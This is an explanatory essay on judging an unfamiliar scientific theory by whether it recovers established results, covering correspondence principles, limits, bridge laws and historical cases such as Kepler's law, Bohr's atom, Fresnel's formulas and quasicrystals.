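# Testing an unfamiliar scientific theory by whether it recovers established results

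## What does it mean for a new theory to recover an old result?

A new scientific theory recovers an old result when it gives the same answer, within measurement accuracy, under the conditions where scientists have already checked that answer. Special relativity yields Newton's laws of motion for bodies much slower than light, and statistical mechanics, which treats matter as a very large number of moving particles, yields the laws of heat. *The Geometry of Reduction* (2018) counts both among many cases in physics where the old laws approximate the new ones. Physicists and chemists check new proposals for this agreement, often before they have new experiments to test them.

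The check is especially useful to an evaluator who does not understand the new theory's concepts. The theory's basic quantities may be unfamiliar and its mathematics may take years to learn, but some of its predictions concern things with known answers, such as the period of a planet or the energy of a moving ball. For example, Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, proposed a quantum theory of gravity that describes a region of spacetime using data on the paths of light at its boundary. The paper then derives the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, and Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections at low energies. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), a Brazilian news report, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra helped with part of the calculations and proofs.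 Research on quantum gravity relies heavily on such derivations. Crowther (2017), in *Inter-theory Relations in Quantum Gravity*, notes that the field lacks new data to explain, so a link to established physics may be its surest contact with observation.

An *established result* is a measured regularity, or a law that measurements have confirmed to a stated accuracy over a stated range of conditions. That range is the result's *domain*. A *recovery test* checks whether a new theory gives the established results, within their accuracy, in their domain. Isaac Newton treated astronomical regularities in roughly this way in his *Principia* of 1687. Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, counts 139 uses in that book of the phrase *quam proxime*, "very nearly", and restates one of Newton's regularities with its restrictions included, as the claim that the planets swept out equal areas around the Sun in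 equal times, very nearly, at least from the 1580s to the 1680s. The black hole entropy formula is not an established result by this definition, because nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, although several different calculations agree on the formula.

A *limit* is what a theory's predictions approach as some dimensionless quantity, such as a ratio of two speeds or two masses, goes to zero or infinity. The quantity has to be dimensionless because a speed is small only in comparison with another speed.

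### Kepler's third law in Newton's theory

Johannes Kepler found that the cube of a planet's mean distance from the Sun, a, divided by the square of its period, T, is the same number for every planet. Newton's theory of gravity gives a slightly different law. For the Sun, of mass M, and a single planet, of mass m,

a³/T² = G(M + m)/4π²

where G is the gravitational constant. The planet's mass enters because the planet pulls on the Sun too, and both bodies circle their common centre of mass. Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, concludes that Newton's theory strictly contradicts Kepler's law. The law could hold exactly only if all the planets had the same mass, which they do not, or had none, and a body without mass would not obey Newton's laws of motion in the first place.

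The size of the disagreement depends on the ratio m/M. Jupiter has about 1/1047 of the Sun's mass, so Newton's law makes its squared period about one part in a thousand shorter than that of a planet of negligible mass at the same distance. The period itself shrinks by half that proportion, which comes to two days in nearly twelve years. For the Earth the shift is about 47 seconds in a year. (The planets also pull on one another, which this calculation leaves out.)

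Newton's theory recovers Kepler's third law even though it contradicts it slightly, because the difference was too small for astronomers of his day to detect. Smith lists seven methods of calculating planetary orbits that Newton knew by 1680, all accurate to about five minutes of arc, a sixth of the Moon's width. Two of them used each planet's period and Kepler's third law to calculate its distance. For Jupiter this gives a distance too small by one part in about 3,100, which shifts the planet's position in the Earth's sky by at most a quarter of a minute of arc, a twentieth of the error the methods already had.

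### Kinetic energy at low speed

Special relativity assigns a body of mass m and speed v the kinetic energy

mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

where c is the speed of light. This looks nothing like Newton's ½mv². The resemblance emerges when one expands the expression in powers of v/c:

½mv² (1 + ¾ v²/c² + ⅝ v⁴/c⁴ + …)

The bracket approaches 1 as v/c goes to zero, and its difference from 1 measures the error in Newton's formula. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed the correction is about 7.4 parts in a billion. The correction reaches one per cent at roughly 11 per cent of the speed of light, and at 90 per cent the relativistic kinetic energy is more than three times the Newtonian value. An evaluator can therefore use the expansion both to recover the old formula and to judge how accurate it is at a given speed.

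The test has to compare the two energies as a ratio. Both are zero for a body at rest, but a wrong theory that gives mv² instead of ½mv² also gives zero there, so agreement at v = 0 cannot distinguish a right theory from a wrong one. Likewise, in Kepler's case, no real planet has m/M equal to zero. A recovery test measures how large the discrepancy is at the speeds and masses of real bodies. In these two examples the discrepancy shrinks smoothly. Singular limits need more care, because the behaviour approached near the end point differs in kind from the behaviour exactly at the end point.

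### Bohr's hydrogen atom

In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed a theory of the atom that openly contradicted classical electrodynamics, in which an electron circling a nucleus radiates light at the frequency at which it orbits and at whole multiples of that frequency. In Bohr's theory, the electron can occupy only certain orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on outwards, and it emits light only when it jumps from one orbit to another. The light's frequency is the difference in energy between the two orbits divided by Planck's constant, h.

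For hydrogen the energy of orbit n is −hcR/n², where R is a constant that spectroscopists had already measured. A jump from orbit n to orbit n − 1 therefore emits light of frequency cR[1/(n − 1)² − 1/n²]. An electron in orbit n, on the classical account, circles 2cR/n³ times a second. Dividing one by the other gives

emitted frequency / orbital frequency = n(2n − 1) / [2(n − 1)²]

which is close to 1 + 3/(2n) when n is large.

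| Jump | Emitted frequency (Hz) | Orbital frequency at the starting orbit (Hz) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2.47 × 10¹⁵ | 8.22 × 10¹⁴ | 3.00 |
| 10 to 9 | 7.71 × 10¹² | 6.58 × 10¹² | 1.17 |
| 100 to 99 | 6.68 × 10⁹ | 6.58 × 10⁹ | 1.015 |
| 1000 to 999 | 6.59 × 10⁶ | 6.58 × 10⁶ | 1.0015 |

The emitted frequency always falls between the orbital frequencies of the two orbits. Far from the nucleus, neighbouring orbits have nearly the same frequency, so the emitted frequency is close to both. Close to the nucleus, the classical prediction is wrong by a factor of three.

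Bohr's theory and classical theory agree only in their numerical results. A classical electron emits all its frequencies at once, but each jump in Bohr's theory emits only one, so the comparison requires many atoms. Bohr insisted that even at large n, only the statistical results converge, and the two descriptions of how light arises remain as different as ever. His model of the atom also shows that a theory can pass such a test and still be wrong, since physicists replaced it in 1925 and 1926.

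### The correspondence principle

Bohr introduced the term "correspondence principle" in 1920, and scholars still disagree about what he meant by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle* sets out three readings. All three rest on the fact that any periodic motion is a sum of harmonics, which are simple oscillations at whole-number multiples of the basic frequency. On the frequency reading, the principle is the agreement in the table, extended to longer jumps. When n is large, a jump across two orbits emits light at twice the orbital frequency, a jump across three at three times, and so on. On the intensity reading, the principle concerns the light's brightness. When n is large, the probability of a jump across a given number of orbits is proportional to the squared amplitude of the harmonic with that number.

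The selection-rule reading is about which jumps can happen, and it applies at every n. An atom can jump two orbits only if the electron's classical motion contains a second harmonic. If the motion has a first and a third harmonic but no second, the electron can go from orbit 100 to orbit 99 or 97, but never to 98. Bohr's 1922 lectures fit this reading best. In them he treated hydrogen's green line (a jump from 4 to 2) as the octave of its red line (3 to 2), although the green frequency is only about 1.35 times the red one. An agreement that holds only for large n could not justify that comparison.

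Other physicists soon used the name more broadly. *Notes to Bohr's Correspondence Principle* (Bokulich and Bokulich, 2020) reports that a historian traced the earliest such use in print to Hendrik Kramers in 1924. Kramers took the principle to require that quantum theory match the classical account at large quantum numbers. By 1933 Max Born was calling it an "unconditionally necessary postulate" that the new mechanics reach the classical results wherever experience had confirmed them. Textbooks such as LibreTexts' *Atomic Spectroscopy and the Correspondence Principle* have kept the broader usage, though *The correspondence principle revisited* (Liboff, 1984) offered two simple systems, a particle in a box and a rigid rotator, as counterexamples to the usual statement about frequencies. Bohr himself disliked the broader usage. When his collaborator Léon Rosenfeld described the principle this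 way, Bohr protested that agreement with classical physics was merely "an obvious requirement for the theory", not a principle.

In 1971 the philosopher of science Heinz Post stated a "General Correspondence Principle", on which an acceptable new theory must account for its predecessor's success by turning into the predecessor under the conditions where tests have confirmed it well. Crowther extends this to any two theories whose domains of success overlap, requiring them to agree at least approximately in the overlap, whether or not one is more fundamental than the other. Philosophers dispute whether every correct theory has to satisfy the generalized principle, but it is accurate enough as a description of what evaluators usually ask for.

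### Three strengths of recovery

Recovering an old result may mean matching the old data, deriving the old equations as an approximation, or explaining why the old theory worked and where it stops working.

Matching the data is the least demanding kind of recovery, and checking it takes the least understanding, because an evaluator only has to compare the predicted numbers with the measured ones. Crowther gives an example from causal dynamical triangulations, an approach to quantum gravity that builds spacetime from small blocks, in which the calculations yield the right number of dimensions. A match can leave open which theory is right, as it did with the planetary methods of 1680. They used five different rules for placing a planet along its orbit, and at most one rule could be exactly right, but the methods all fitted the observations about equally well.

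Deriving the old equations recovers more results. If an equation holds approximately throughout a domain, so do its consequences there, including those that nobody has yet computed from the new theory. This is why Crowther describes correspondence as a "shortcut to results". In string theory, for instance, the spacetime around a string must obey an equation that becomes Einstein's field equations at large distances.

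However, the shortcut can miss things. *Interpretation Neutrality in the Classical Domain of Quantum Theory* (2015) objects that "the limit of a theory" has no exact mathematical meaning, and that people who use the phrase often require only that something like a limit connect parts of the two theories. Recovering ½mv² from relativity doesn't settle how velocities add or how forces act, and the success of Newtonian mechanics also depended on those laws. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) therefore distinguishes having the old theory as a mathematical limit from covering the whole domain in which the old theory works. The recovery test defined above requires the second. In practice nobody rederives every old result, and Crowther accepts that experts have to judge when the links they have are enough.

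The most demanding claim is that the new theory explains the old one's success. Fletcher (2019), in *On the Reduction of General Relativity to Newtonian Gravitation*, describes this as explaining why an older, simpler theory "continues to be as successful as it is". Newton's theory explains why Kepler's third law works in the solar system, where the Sun far outweighs every planet. It also identifies where the law must fail: for a pair of stars of equal mass, a³/T² is twice what it would be for a light planet circling one of them. Similarly, Smith notes that Kepler's rule of equal areas would hold exactly under Newton's theory if there were no forces from other orbiting bodies, and that the theory specifies no such circumstances for any of the four competing rules. A match with the data alone could not have distinguished the area rule from its competitors.

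Popper argues that a theory which corrects its predecessor in this way cannot be ad hoc, since it does not simply repeat what it set out to explain, and that the predecessor's successes therefore count as independent evidence for it. But contradicting the predecessor does not seem to be enough, because anyone could add a small arbitrary term to Kepler's law and contradict it just as much. Newton's correction is more convincing because he could not choose its size. It depends on Jupiter's mass, which astronomers can work out separately from the orbits of Jupiter's moons. Such corrections can also be tested. According to Smith, by the end of the nineteenth century calculations from Newton's theory gave the positions of the planets and their satellites to within two or three seconds of arc, about a hundred times more accurately than Kepler's rules.

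## Must a correct new theory recover its predecessors?

A correct theory cannot contradict a correct measurement, so it must reproduce the results that measurements have confirmed, at least to the accuracy of those measurements. Philosophers of science disagree about what else it must keep from the old theory. The old theory also had laws, explanations and claims about what the world contains, and an evaluator who insists on keeping all of these may reject a correct theory.

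### Post's principle and Popper's

Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, writes Heinz Post's General Correspondence Principle as an equation:

S* = T(L | Q)

Here S* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory and L is the new theory. Q is a condition that restricts L to the old theory's domain, such as speeds far below that of light, and T translates the new vocabulary into the old. Post allowed the agreement to be approximate. He expected the lower levels of a theory, those closest to experiment, to survive best. His favourite example was the periodic table, which kept its ordering of the elements after quantum mechanics changed the account of what an atom is.

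Post also denied that new theories lose any of their predecessors' explanatory successes. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, had argued that they do, and philosophers now call such cases Kuhn losses. Post found only one exception in the physics and chemistry of the previous 300 years. He accepted, however, that the successful part of an old theory may look smaller once the new theory is available. This makes his claim hard to refute, because what the new theory must recover then depends partly on the new theory itself. An evaluator can avoid this circularity by listing the confirmed results, with their accuracy, before looking at the new theory.

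The exception was quantum mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Post held that classical mechanics cannot be reduced to it, and he counted this as a shortcoming of quantum mechanics rather than of his principle. Elsewhere he said that theories that fail the principle belong in the "wastepaper basket". If one of the best-confirmed theories in physics fails the principle, the principle is probably too strict. Post objected that quantum mechanics lacked a general derivation of classical mechanics, but he could cite no wrong prediction about a planet or a billiard ball.

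Karl Popper's version is easier to satisfy. In *The Rationality of Scientific Revolutions* (1975), he required a new theory to contradict its predecessor yet give results at least as good wherever the predecessor had succeeded. For example, Galileo took the acceleration of a falling body to be constant. In Newton's theory, it increases as the body nears the Earth's centre, by about three parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres, a change Galileo could not have detected. Newton's theory corrects Galileo's law and contains it as an approximation.

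### Does the demand protect old theories?

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that demands of this kind favour whichever theory came first. He criticised the "consistency condition", which requires new hypotheses to agree with accepted theories. The blog post *Feyerabend 3* (2018) quotes his complaint that the condition is unreasonable because it "preserves the older theory". If two theories fit every measurement equally well but contradict each other, the condition rejects the later one, even if it is better.

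Feyerabend added that the condition suppresses evidence, since people discover some facts that count against a theory only by working with a rival. His best-known example is Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid. The liquid's heat keeps the particles moving, which the exact nineteenth-century form of the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Physicists recognised this violation by using the kinetic theory of heat, which contradicts the exact law. They could not have shown it by measuring the heat that a single particle exchanges with the liquid.

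This is a good argument against the consistency condition, but the recovery test compares a new theory with measurements, not with the old theory's exact claims. The kinetic theory fails the consistency condition because it allows violations of the second law, but it passes the recovery test because those violations are far too small and rare to notice in a steam engine. Feyerabend's own account leaves room for such cases, since *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* describes pairs of theories that are incompatible but "experimentally indistinguishable" in the domain they share.

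That paper argues against two stronger demands, that the old laws follow strictly from the new ones and that the old terms keep their meanings. Feyerabend's example was the medieval theory of impetus, on which a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower has put an inner force into it. If nothing opposes the impetus, it stays constant and the stone moves at constant speed. Newton's theory predicts the same motion, and the stone's momentum, mv, equals its impetus in size. But impetus was supposed to cause the motion, while momentum is a result of it. In Newton's theory no force pushes the stone, so the theory recovers the correct numbers of the impetus theory without its central concept.

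The same paper raises a harder objection, about the measurements themselves. Scientists use theories to correct and select their instrument readings, so a new theory can change the evidence for the old one. Astronomers, for instance, determine the apparent brightness of stars very differently now than they did in the seventeenth century. Feyerabend denied that even the raw readings stay the same, because he thought that the plainest report takes its meaning from a theory. He may be right about meanings, but a change of meaning does not alter which mark the pointer stood at. A new theory that reinterprets an old measurement still has to account for the reading.

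Feyerabend took Post's case for continuity seriously. He called Post's paper "brilliant" and "a partial antidote" to the view he himself was defending, as French and Kamminga note in *Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics* (1993), a volume in Post's honour.

### Explanations that new theories lose

Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a new theory usually solves more problems than its predecessor but gives up some of the old solutions. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals contain phlogiston, a substance that escapes when things burn, and that ores lack it. This explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced the phlogiston theory without explaining the resemblance. Chemists now explain it by the loosely held outer electrons of metal atoms, but no one could have given that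 explanation before the discovery of the electron in 1897. An evaluator in the 1780s who required a new theory to keep every explanation its predecessor offered would have rejected Lavoisier's theory.

René Descartes's theory of the planets is a more awkward case for the recovery test. Descartes held that a whirlpool of fine matter carries the planets around the Sun, which explains why they all circle in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Newton's laws allow a planet to circle the other way, so physicists who adopted them lost Descartes's explanation and could not derive the pattern astronomers had observed. They had to take the pattern as a fact about how the planets started out, until later theories traced it to the rotating cloud from which the Sun and planets formed.

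The recovery test can reasonably require a theory to reproduce a known regularity once someone supplies the starting conditions, but the theory should get no credit for those conditions. Requiring it to derive every known regularity from its laws alone would be too strict.

Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, concedes that an old theory always contains some theorem or explanation with no exact counterpart in the new one, and asks which of these losses are significant. Hartmann suspects that this makes the principle impossible to refute, if the parts called "significant" are simply those that survive. Measurement offers an independent criterion, since it confirmed that the planets orbit in the same direction but not that a whirlpool carries them.

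Kuhn also argued that words such as "mass" change their meaning between theories, which makes it less clear what the two theories agree about.

### Successful theories about things that do not exist

In a 1981 paper, *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that were successful in their time but whose central entities do not exist by present standards. One theory held that heat was a fluid called caloric, and another that light was a vibration in the ether, a medium that filled all of space. Laudan concluded that success is poor evidence of truth. He also thought that history gave no general support to the idea that new theories preserve the laws and mechanisms of old ones, because the cases where they did were exceptional and came mostly from mechanics.

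John Worrall, another philosopher of science, replied in 1989 that much of the mathematics survives even when the entities do not. His main example was the work of Augustin Fresnel, who in the 1820s calculated how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Fresnel thought of light as a vibration of an elastic ether. If the light arrives at angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at angle r, the amplitude of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming one and ignoring its sign, is

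sin(i − r)/sin(i + r) or tan(i − r)/tan(i + r)

depending on the light's polarization, the direction in which it vibrates. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory describes light as a wave of electric and magnetic fields, and the same two formulas follow from it. For light that meets ordinary glass (refractive index 1.5) at 45 degrees, both theories give a reflected share of 9.2 per cent of the energy for one polarization and 0.8 per cent for the other. Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates, but right about how the quantities depend on one another.

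Worrall admitted that the example is unusually neat, because the equations carry over unchanged. More often the old equations reappear only as a limit of the new ones. Saunders finds continuity even in Ptolemy's astronomy, where planets move on epicycles, circles whose centres travel on other circles. In modern notation such a path is a sum of terms c·exp(iωt), one for each circle, and physicists still analyse periodic motion with sums of this kind. However, a sum with enough terms can approximate almost any periodic path, so the survival of this mathematics is weak evidence that Ptolemy was right about the heavens. Hartmann points out that two theories can share a mathematical structure and still differ in their numerical predictions, so an evaluator has to check the predictions as well as the form of the equations.

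### How much of a theory has to carry over?

Even apart from lost explanations and missing entities, the generalized principle may hold only for parts of theories. In *Heuristics and the generalized correspondence principle*, Radder (1991) concluded from the history of quantum mechanics and other cases that theories correspond mainly in their mathematics and empirical results, and much less in their concepts. According to Hartmann, one of Radder's objections is that Einstein's formula for the energy of a body at rest, E = m₀c², stays the same at low speeds and does not become any equation of classical mechanics.

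The objection refutes the claim that every equation of the new theory must turn into an old one, but the recovery test only checks whether the new theory gives each confirmed result of the old one. The new theory may contain additions, provided that they do not make its predictions wrong in the old theory's domain. Rest energy is harmless there because, as long as the masses stay the same, it adds the same constant to the total energy before and after any process, and the constant cancels.

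Sometimes it is unclear which predecessor a theory has to recover. Physicists explain conventional superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, with the BCS theory of 1957. In 1986 they discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures. Hartmann describes how some theorists then stayed as close as possible to the BCS theory, while others proposed models that do not turn into it in any limit. He asks whether the requirement to recover predecessors obliges physicists to abandon the second group of models. It should not if those models concern only the new materials, because the BCS theory has no confirmed results there to recover. But a theory that claims to cover every superconductor has to match the BCS theory's successes with the conventional ones.

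Hartmann distinguishes seven ways in which successive theories can correspond, from shared terms to shared mathematical structures, and doubts that any single principle covers them all. Bohr's atom and quantum mechanics, for instance, give approximately the same hydrogen spectrum from very different assumptions about electrons. Hartmann (2007), in *Modeling High-Temperature Superconductivity*, concludes that a principle like Post's is at best one tool that might guide scientists.

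The historical record may also make the principle look better supported than it is. Hartmann considers the possibility that scientists keep old mathematics partly because starting again takes a lot of work and slows their careers, though he thinks this is not the whole explanation. To the extent that this happens, the continuity Post found reflects scientists' habits as well as the features of correct theories.

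Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, goes further and argues that nobody has given a compelling justification for the principle as a rule of method. Shaffer takes the rule to mean changing the old theory as little as possible while removing its conflicts with the data. That rule needs a defence, since a correct theory might require a large change. The recovery test, by contrast, applies to a finished theory, however much it changes the old one, and rests only on the fact that a theory is wrong wherever it contradicts a correct measurement.

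### Attempts to prove a theorem

It may be possible to prove that new theories must correspond to old ones. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, presents a theorem meant to answer Laudan. It applies when at least two kinds of test can reveal a concept of the old theory. Here φ is the concept, A₁ and A₂ are two test conditions, and R₁ and R₂ are the results that reveal φ in each. In phlogiston theory, φ might be "rich in phlogiston", with A₁ being roasting a metal in air and A₂ exposing it to acid. A chemist who saw R₁ could infer φ and then predict R₂ without having put that metal in acid.

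Suppose that a new theory makes the same predictions from one kind of test to the other, and reaches them through its own theoretical description. Schurz also assumes that both theories are consistent and that neither implies which tests people will carry out. It follows that the new theory contains a concept φ* that applies to exactly the same things as φ under all the conditions the tests cover. The counterpart of richness in phlogiston is electropositivity, the tendency of atoms to give up electrons, and the release of phlogiston corresponds to the giving up of electrons. Phlogiston itself has no counterpart, because the tests never determined what it was. In caloric theory, the amount of caloric in a body corresponds to the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

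The theorem explains how a theory can be partly right even if it is wrong about what exists. Schurz discusses its limits. It cannot connect Aristotle's physics with Newton's, because Aristotle assigned a separate cause to each kind of motion and no concept linked different tests. A concept's counterpart may also split in two outside the shared domain. Most importantly for an evaluator, the theorem assumes that the new theory recovers the old predictions and derives a correspondence of concepts from that, so it gives no independent reason why recovery must succeed.

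Users of LessWrong, an online forum, call the generalized principle "Egan's law", after the science-fiction writer Greg Egan's phrase "it all adds up to normality". Some have looked for an "Egan's theorem" that would justify it more rigorously. Ideally, given a pattern in some data that is too regular to be chance, such a theorem would show what any good model of the data must contain. They hoped for a structural result, such as which variables become independent once others are known, because concluding only that the model must predict the pattern would be too trivial.

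*A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework*, a LessWrong post, proves a limited result about maximum-entropy models. Such a model is the most spread-out probability distribution that fits a given list of averages, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond them. Suppose an old model and a new one are built from the averages of different features of the data, and all of these averages are exactly right. Then either the new model already implies the old averages, or a model built from both lists predicts the data strictly better than the new one.

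The proof is short. With features fᵢ and known averages μᵢ, the model assigns to an observation x the probability

p(x) = (1/Z) exp[Σ λᵢ(fᵢ(x) − μᵢ)]

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and one chooses the numbers λᵢ to make Z as small as possible. A smaller Z means better predictions, because the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the real data is −log Z. The combined model has a λ for every feature on both lists. Setting the λs of the old features to zero turns it back into the new model, so its smallest Z cannot be larger than the new model's. If it is smaller, the combined model predicts better. If the two are equal, and only one choice of λs reaches the minimum, then the models are identical and the new model already has the old averages right.

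For example, a new model that uses only a mean of 0 and an average square of 1 is the bell curve, for which the average of x⁴ is 3. If the old model correctly gave 3 for that average, the new model recovers the result. If the correct value is 2.8, the new model is wrong about it, and adding that value to the facts it uses gives a better model.

The post describes the underlying idea as "kind of trivial". The theorem requires exact averages, which no laboratory has, and two models that describe the same observable data. The combined model predicts better but explains nothing, because it just adds the old facts to the new ones. The theorem also does not address the two models' concepts or causes. It shows that a model which misses an old result can be improved, which is a much weaker result than the structural theorem LessWrong's users were looking for.

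### Quasicrystals and the danger of a domain that is too wide

All these arguments depend on the evaluator knowing where the old result holds. If the evaluator thinks it holds more widely than it does, the recovery test can lead them to reject a correct theory, as the discovery of quasicrystals shows.

Crystallographers understood crystals as solids whose atoms form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. They had long known a theorem that such a pattern can look the same after a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth of a turn, but never after a fifth. In the proof, each point of the repeating lattice is given whole-number coordinates. A rotation that carries the lattice onto itself is then a table of whole numbers, so the sum along the table's diagonal is also a whole number. For a rotation by an angle θ in a plane, that sum is always 2 cos θ. It is a whole number for 60, 90, 120 and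 180 degrees, but for a fifth of a turn, 72 degrees, it is about 0.618.

In April 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The beam produced sharp spots, which crystallographers took as a sign of a repeating pattern. But the spots had tenfold symmetry, and further tests showed that the alloy had fivefold axes. Many colleagues thought this was impossible. After Shechtman and three co-authors published the result in 1984, the chemist Linus Pauling argued that the alloy was made of ordinary cubic crystals, grown together at angles that imitated fivefold symmetry.

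The theorem is correct, but it covers only patterns that repeat, and the atoms in Shechtman's alloy have an orderly arrangement that never repeats exactly. Crystallographers had confirmed the permitted symmetries in a great many repeating crystals and had extended the rule to every solid that gives sharp spots. Anyone who treated the extended rule as an established result would have rejected the correct theory of the alloy. In the early 1990s the International Union of Crystallography dropped the requirement of repetition from its definition of a crystal, and in 2011 Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

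The theory of quasicrystals passes the test when the domain is drawn correctly. Physicists can describe the alloy's structure as a slice through a repeating lattice in six dimensions. In that lattice, the diagonal sum for a fifth of a turn is exactly 1, a whole number, so the theorem allows the rotation. Tilting the slice to certain angles makes its pattern repeat and removes the fivefold symmetry, as the theorem requires.

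An evaluator can therefore reasonably require a new theory to pass the recovery test, provided that the domain covers only conditions in which people have made the measurements. If the theory contradicts a rule extended beyond those conditions, the evaluator has reason to look for new measurements there, but not yet to reject the theory. The theory also doesn't have to keep the old picture of the world. Maxwell's theory had to reproduce Fresnel's percentages, but could do so without his elastic ether.

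## How are an unfamiliar theory's quantities matched to measurable ones?

To compare a theory with measurements, an evaluator must know which of the theory's quantities correspond to which instrument readings. The rule that specifies this is the theory's *mapping*. The mapping was easy to overlook in the kinetic energy example because relativity and Newton's mechanics both use the words "speed" and "mass". A theory with unfamiliar concepts lacks such shared terms. Suppose a new theory contains a quantity χ that becomes proportional to a gas's pressure times its volume when some ratio is small. The theory has recovered a well-known law if χ corresponds to the gas's temperature, but it is wrong if χ corresponds to the square of the temperature. The calculation of the limit is the same in both cases, so it cannot test the theory until someone specifies what χ corresponds to.

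A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. List the measurable quantities that appear in the established results.
2. Propose a rule that assigns each of them to a quantity, or a combination of quantities, in the new theory.
3. Use a few measurements, the calibration cases, to set the units and any other constants in the rule.
4. Freeze the rule.
5. Use it to predict the remaining results, and compare them with the measurements.

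The calibration cases don't count as successes, because the evaluator has adjusted the rule to fit them.

A mapping can be more complicated than a list of matched quantities. Kepler's ellipses describe where Mars is relative to the Sun, but astronomers on the moving Earth measure only its direction in the sky. To compare the two, they subtract the Earth's position from Mars's and calculate the direction of the difference. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) builds a Keplerian model with explicit rules of this kind. The rules depend on the Earth's orbit, so a failed prediction for Mars may come from an error in the mapping rather than in the theory of Mars.

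### Temperature and the motion of molecules

Newton's mechanics has no concept of temperature, yet with a suitable mapping it yields the law of gases. Consider a cubic box with sides of length L that holds N molecules, each of mass m. A molecule that hits a wall head-on at speed u bounces back, which changes its momentum by 2mu, and it returns to the same wall every 2L/u seconds. It therefore exerts an average force of mu²/L. Adding up the molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives a pressure of Nm⟨u²⟩/V, where V is the volume and ⟨u²⟩ is the average of u². The molecules move equally in all three directions, so ⟨u²⟩ is a third of their mean squared speed, and

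PV = ⅔E

where E is the total kinetic energy of the molecules' movement through the box.

Experimenters found the law PV = nRT. Here n is the amount of gas in moles (a mole is a fixed number of molecules), R is a constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and T is the thermometer reading in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. The two equations can't be compared directly, because one contains E and the other T. The proposed mapping makes T proportional to the mean kinetic energy per molecule.

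One calibration case sets the constant. A mole of helium at 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure fills about 22.4 litres, so PV is 2,271 joules and E is about 3,410 joules. Dividing E by the temperature, 273.15 kelvins, gives 12.5 joules per kelvin, which is 3R/2. With that constant fixed, mechanics predicts the pressure of helium at other temperatures and volumes, and the pressure of other gases.

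These predictions still don't test the factor of ⅔. If a mistake in the derivation gave PV = ⅓E, the calibration would make the constant twice as large, and every predicted pressure would stay the same. Measuring the heat needed to warm the gas in a closed container would reveal the mistake. In a gas of single atoms, all the heat goes into the atoms' motion, so warming a mole by one kelvin should take 12.5 joules under the correct theory and 24.9 under the mistaken one. Helium and argon both take about 12.5. Nitrogen takes about 20.8, because its two-atom molecules also rotate. The mapping therefore has to specify the energy of the molecules' movement from place to place, not their total energy.

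### What happens if each gas has its own mapping

Suppose a wrong theory gives PV = ⅔E for helium but PV = ⅓E for argon. If the evaluator uses helium to set the constant relating E to temperature and keeps it for argon, the theory fails because it predicts half of argon's true pressure. It would pass if the evaluator fitted a separate constant for argon. With ten gases and ten constants, calibration uses ten of the measurements, and the rest can test only whether pressure rises in proportion to temperature.

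Even that test no longer works if the mapping for each gas may be any function instead of a constant. If a theory predicts that PV = E²/b for some constant b, its defender can define T as E²/(nRb), and the gas law follows exactly. Any theory in which PV depends on E could pass this way, because the derivation only restates the definition of T.

The behavior of mixed gases gives a physical reason to insist on one mapping between mean kinetic energy and temperature for all gases. Statistical mechanics predicts that when two gases mix, collisions even out the mean kinetic energy of their molecules, even if the molecules have very different masses. Thermometers show that the temperatures even out too. If each gas had a separate mapping, this agreement would be a coincidence.

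### Nagel's bridge laws

Philosophers call rules like the one for temperature bridge laws, following Ernest Nagel. In Nagel's 1961 account, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other theory's assumptions and the bridge laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel thought a bridge law might express a connection of meaning, a convention, or a fact about the world.

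The gas mapping is partly convention and partly fact. It isn't part of what "temperature" means, since people used thermometers competently without any idea of molecules. The size of the kelvin is a convention, so the constant's numerical value depends on that choice. It is a fact that the same constant works for helium and argon, and for both pressure and heat. Only this factual part can count in the theory's favour.

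Nagel also required bridge laws to be well established and not arbitrarily chosen. Later critics objected that scientists infer bridge laws from similarities between the two theories rather than starting with them. Most people would probably arrive at the gas mapping this way, since PV = ⅔E looks like PV = nRT. If so, the form of the gas law helped to select the mapping, so the heat measurements are the better test.

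Kenneth Schaffner, another philosopher of science, extended Nagel's account to cases in which the new theory corrects the old one. In his version, the new theory and the bridge laws must yield a corrected law that closely resembles the old one. Real gases require this amendment, because a theory that yielded PV = nRT exactly would predict their volumes incorrectly. For example, a mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure takes up about 0.7 per cent less space than that law implies, and a molecular theory that includes the attraction between molecules predicts such a reduction.

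Some philosophers doubt that the standard example is a reduction. Needham argues that when the new theory is stated properly, with all the conditions the derivation needs, gas temperature does not reduce to mean molecular kinetic energy. The mapping also has a limited domain. Radiation in a hot oven has a temperature but no molecules, and the electrons in a metal keep a large kinetic energy even near absolute zero. The mapping holds for dilute gases, which is enough for a recovery test, but an evaluator should not apply it to metals.

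### Does "mass" mean the same thing in both theories?

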